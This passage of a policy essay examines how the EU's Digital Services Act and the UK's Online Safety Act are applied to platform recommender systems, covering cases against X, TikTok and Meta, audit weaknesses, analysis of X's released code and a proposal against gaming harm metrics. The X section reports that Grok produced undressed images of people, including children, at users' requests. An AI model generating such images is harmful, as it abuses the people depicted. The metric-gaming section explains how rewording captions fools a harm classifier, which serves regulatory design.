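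## Regulators, independent audits and access to code and data

American courts usually consider a ranking system after somebody has been hurt. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to look for risks beforehand, and gives regulators, auditors and researchers several ways to check the platforms' work. The first companies have had to comply since August 2023, and some weaknesses have become clear.

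### What the DSA requires

These parts of the law matter most for ranking systems:

- Main parameters (Article 27). A platform has to explain in plain language what its recommender system mainly relies on. If it offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily.
- Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35). Every year a platform has to assess the systemic risks it creates, including those from the design of its recommender system, and take effective measures against them.
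- Independent audit (Article 37). An outside firm has to check each year whether the platform complies.
- A feed without profiling (Article 38). Users must have at least one option that doesn't rely on predictions about them. A chronological feed would qualify.
- Data access (Article 40). A platform has to explain its system to regulators on request and give approved researchers non-public data.

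Article 27 covers most platforms, and the other articles cover only the very large ones. None of them limits how much harmful material a feed may recommend. The platform rates its own risks, so a great deal depends on whether it measures the right thing. An auditor paid by the platform checks its compliance, and the European Commission can then fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

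### X and Grok

In December 2025, X received the first fine under the DSA, €120 million for three breaches: a misleading blue checkmark that anyone could buy, an inadequate public library of ads, and poor data access for researchers. As Bekavac and Mayer point out, none of these concerned ranking. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposals to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

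In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, X's language model, and extended an older case to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender system. X users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more, and doubts that regulators who can't enforce the law here could enforce it against more contested harms. That is probably right, but success against Grok wouldn't prove much about feeds, because stopping a chatbot from making illegal images is simpler than deciding how a platform should rank legal videos.

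### TikTok's rabbit holes

The Commission has come closest to challenging ranking itself in its case against TikTok. In February 2026 it objected to addictive features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and in July to how TikTok protects minors. On November 6 it preliminarily found that the "For You" feed breaks Articles 34 and 35 by leading users into "rabbit holes". The Commission uses this term for long runs of similar videos, whether or not the videos become more extreme. YouTube researchers would call such a run a filter bubble.

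Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called the case the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Investigators studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they think the harm comes from repetition. They obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok's system for mixing in other subjects is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

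The Commission kept its test methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking them. The findings are, however, consistent with Amnesty's tests with fictitious 13-year-olds. TikTok can still see the evidence and contest it before any final decision.

TikTok identified rabbit holes as a risk in its 2025 risk assessment, which Isola (2026) examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The company placed them under "online engagement risks", which it rated medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. That category also includes dangerous challenges and excessive use, so rabbit holes have no rating of their own. TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against rabbit holes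 applies to videos that it allows, so the number of removals doesn't show whether teenagers still get one sad video after another. TikTok also reported how many people used its well-being tools, which doesn't show whether the tools helped.

TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin reports that, according to an internal review revealed by Bloomberg, the company made design changes to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16, in February 2022, after watching many videos in a row about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him, but comparing the control group with other users could show how much the changes reduced exposure.

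The Commission wants TikTok to base its video recommendations more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as viewing time. In September it also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could weaken the rule, since a platform that gave survey answers 1% of the weight might comply.

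The Commission's case against TikTok over Romania's presidential election has produced fewer results. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round after videos promoting him spread on TikTok. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result, and in December the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok's handling of election risks. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, write that networks of inauthentic accounts helped make him more visible through TikTok's recommender. This is plausible, because a system that ranks by engagement counts any fake engagement it fails to detect, but it doesn't show how many votes the videos changed.

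The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a finding on the election. The rabbit hole finding was its fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and none has yet had far-reaching consequences for the company, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

### Meta's scam ads

The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in 2024, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that the company had made it too hard for researchers to get data and for users to report illegal content. On December 3, 2026, it made a further preliminary finding about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, many of which use AI-generated images of public figures who appear to have made money from an investment. Users in the EU saw scam ads billions of times, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach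 of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

That count doesn't show how common the ads were, because the Commission didn't give the total number of ads shown. The more damaging evidence is that Meta had identified the risk, which then stayed largely the same through its first four annual assessments. The Commission suggests that Meta verify who its advertisers are, let users report scam ads in bulk and exchange warnings with banks. Meta can now respond, and could face a fine if the Commission confirms the finding.

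### The UK's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act focuses on illegal content and on children, whereas the DSA also covers risks to elections and public debate. Ofcom, the UK regulator, gives platforms more specific instructions. Under its codes, for example, risky services should keep content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations. The maximum fine is higher, at 10% of worldwide revenue. But the Act doesn't require yearly independent audits or a feed without profiling.

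According to Burnat and Davidson's *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026), Ofcom has also proposed that platforms collect safety measurements when they test changes to their recommender systems. These measurements could show the effect of a change before it reaches all users.

### What the auditors checked

Solarova and colleagues compared the first DSA audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three, and KPMG, another accounting firm, audited TikTok. Both firms followed a standard that draws on financial auditing. They inspected documents and settings, watched procedures, interviewed staff and repeated some checks.

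| Question | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users change their recommendations? | Compared results before and after a change and found an influence | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not determine that the options worked throughout the period |
| Does the platform know who is a minor? | Reported "reasonable accuracy", with no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on child protection because of the Commission's case |
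| Can advertisers target people by sensitive data? | Checked that the menu doesn't offer sensitive categories | Noted that advertisers are contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocks banned keywords |

Most of these checks show that a control exists, but not how much effect it has. If turning off personalisation cut the share of posts chosen by profiling from 90% to 85%, an auditor could truthfully report that the setting influences the feed, although the user would hardly notice the change.

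KPMG said it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" TikTok had made to its recommender systems. Platforms keep retraining their ranking models, so a test done in March is weak evidence of how they behave in June. EY presumably faced the same difficulty, but its reports reached positive conclusions. An audit system that rewards platforms when their auditors express fewer doubts discourages close scrutiny.

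A Dutch case also raises doubts about EY's approach. EY found Meta's options "directly and easily accessible", but in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make its feeds without profiling easier to reach and to stop its apps from switching users back to the personalised feed. Meta said it would appeal. The apps may have changed since the period EY audited, but an auditor could easily confirm that an option exists without checking whether the app keeps the user's choice.

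Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the provisions they chose don't include the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Later audits may be better, but the platform will still choose and pay its auditor, as Meta did with the reviewer of its housing ads. The researchers recommend that auditors also run fake accounts and record what the platform recommends to those accounts.

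### Ads that the law doesn't count

Some of the same researchers then tested TikTok this way in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026). Article 28 of the DSA bans platforms from using profiling to show ads to minors. The researchers ran three pairs of fake accounts in Germany for an hour a day over ten days. In each pair, one account posed as a minor aged 16 or 17 and the other as an adult aged 20 or 21 with the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). A language model classified the 7,095 videos the accounts received, and its labels for the type of ad matched those of human reviewers in about 90% of a sample.

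TikTok showed the adults 515 ads that it had been paid to run and the minors only 28, four of which matched the minor's interest. This suggests that TikTok was obeying the ban. But 28 ads are too few to be sure, and three of the seven shown to the gaming account were about gaming.

The minors also received 223 videos that promoted a product without a label, and 204 of these (91%) matched their interests. The DSA doesn't count such videos as ads because its definition covers only content the platform is paid to promote, not content a brand pays an influencer to post.

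To measure profiling, the researchers combined labelled and unlabelled promotions by creators and brands. Beauty accounted for 136 of 148 promotions (92%) shown to the minor interested in beauty, compared with a baseline of 5 of 89 (6%) for the other two minors. The profiling effect was the difference, 86 percentage points. For ordinary paid ads shown to adults, whom platforms may profile, it was only 10 to 16 points.

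That contrast doesn't show that TikTok was aiming promotions at children, because its recommender may treat an unlabelled beauty promotion like any other beauty video, and an account that likes beauty videos will get a lot of them. Comparing the promotions with ordinary videos would have tested this. Either way, the system selected commercial content to suit a 16-year-old's interests, which is close to what Article 28 is meant to prevent.

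The researchers want EU law to define ads by their commercial purpose and to require platforms to find unlabeled ads. Platforms could probably do this more accurately than the researchers' model, but they would still mislabel some ordinary videos as ads.

### Reading X's code

Article 40 doesn't mention source code, but it doesn't rule out requests for it. Bekavac and Mayer used X's September 2025 code release to find out how much an auditor could learn from it. Because the release has about 615,000 lines, they used what they call a backwards walk instead of reading it from beginning to end. They started at the finished "For You" page and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, until they could trace it no further or it led outside the release.

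They also checked whether the current system could reach each piece of code. The release contained leftover code from 2023 that referred to 36 missing settings, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who skipped this check might accuse X of using mechanisms it had abandoned.

They then sorted the components into four tiers:

| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example |
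|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Dropping posts more than 48 hours old |
| II, parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | Lowering the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III, interface only | A request to another system and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's labels for posts |
| IV, opaque | Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into the search for candidates |

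The walk through the code reached 13 points where working code depends on something X didn't release. These missing pieces are among the most important parts of the system and include the ranking models, the real values of the 30 weights, Grok's prompts and the definitions of its labels. For example, the explicit boost for paying subscribers no longer operates in the 2025 code, but the ranking model still receives an author's subscription status. The released code doesn't show whether the model uses that status to raise a post's score, lower it or neither.

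Adding a language model makes the code even less informative. X's 2023 release included the design of a classifier for abusive posts, though not its trained values. The new filters in the 2025 code rely on Grok's labels instead, and the release doesn't define "spam" or "low quality". Reading the code therefore can't show whether Grok gives posts in one dialect the "low quality" label more often.

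Releasing Grok's prompts and weights would help auditors, but they would also need the labels X had stored when it ranked a post, because Grok might label the same post differently on a second run. Other platforms may soon have the same problem, since Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta is merging language models with its recommendation systems.

Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the released code that contradicts this. But the system can record how many left- and right-leaning posts each user received, and the released code doesn't show who uses those records.

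X has some good reason for secrecy, because spammers could use the exact rules to avoid its filters. Confidential access for approved researchers would reduce that risk, and the 13 dead ends could serve as a list of what to request.

Even complete access wouldn't make causes easy to find. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) built a recommender with nine methods of finding candidates and tested which ones were responsible for including or excluding an item. Switching the methods off one at a time identified at most 7.45% of the cases of responsibility. If two methods both find a video, it disappears only when both are switched off, so testing them one at a time misses their role.

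An auditor therefore has to try combinations of switches and rerun every later stage for each one. Nine switches have 512 combinations, which is manageable in a small academic system. X's 2025 code merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and switching each source on or off gives about 34 billion combinations.

One Commission official said the TikTok investigation "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That makes sense for proving exposure, since a test account can show that a teenager gets a hundred sad videos in a row. But the platform is usually best placed to decide which component to repair.

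### Gaming a published metric

A platform can pass a test of what its feed recommends while still recommending harmful content if it knows how the auditor will score the recommendations. Suppose a regulator uses software to score each recommended video from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and sets a maximum average of 0.20. A video promoting a starvation diet scores 0.95 with its original caption and 0.15 with a blander one. The platform could recommend only the version with the blander caption and pass with an average of 0.15, although every recommendation would be harmful.

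Burnat and Davidson propose a fix called a semantic envelope. The auditor decides in advance which versions have the same meaning and gives them all the highest score any of them receives. Both versions of the diet video would then score 0.95. If its harmless videos score 0.05, the platform could give the diet video at most one in six recommendations, because (1/6 × 0.95) + (5/6 × 0.05) = 0.20.

The method also puts a ceiling on harm, even when the auditor doesn't know which videos the platform will choose:

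harmful share of recommendations ≤ average envelope score ÷ lowest envelope score of any harmful group

The ceiling here is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 21%. In 500 simulated catalogues with a limit of 0.20, a platform that pursued only its own benefit showed only harmful content under the ordinary metric, compared with an average of 11.6% harmful content under the envelope.

The simulations, which used invented data, show that the trick is possible but not that any platform has tried it. The fix also depends on grouping items correctly. A news report about starvation diets may use many of the same words as a video promoting them, and grouping the two would penalise the report. The software must also recognise at least one version of each harmful item. If every version of the diet video scored 0.05 or less, the ceiling would be at least 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 400%, which is too high to rule anything out.

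Keeping the test secret, as the Commission did with TikTok, guards against ways of gaming it that nobody has thought of yet. But a platform can't aim for a standard it doesn't know, and the public can't judge whether the test was fair. A regulator could keep some of the advantages of both secrecy and disclosure by publishing the scoring rule and keeping only the test accounts secret.
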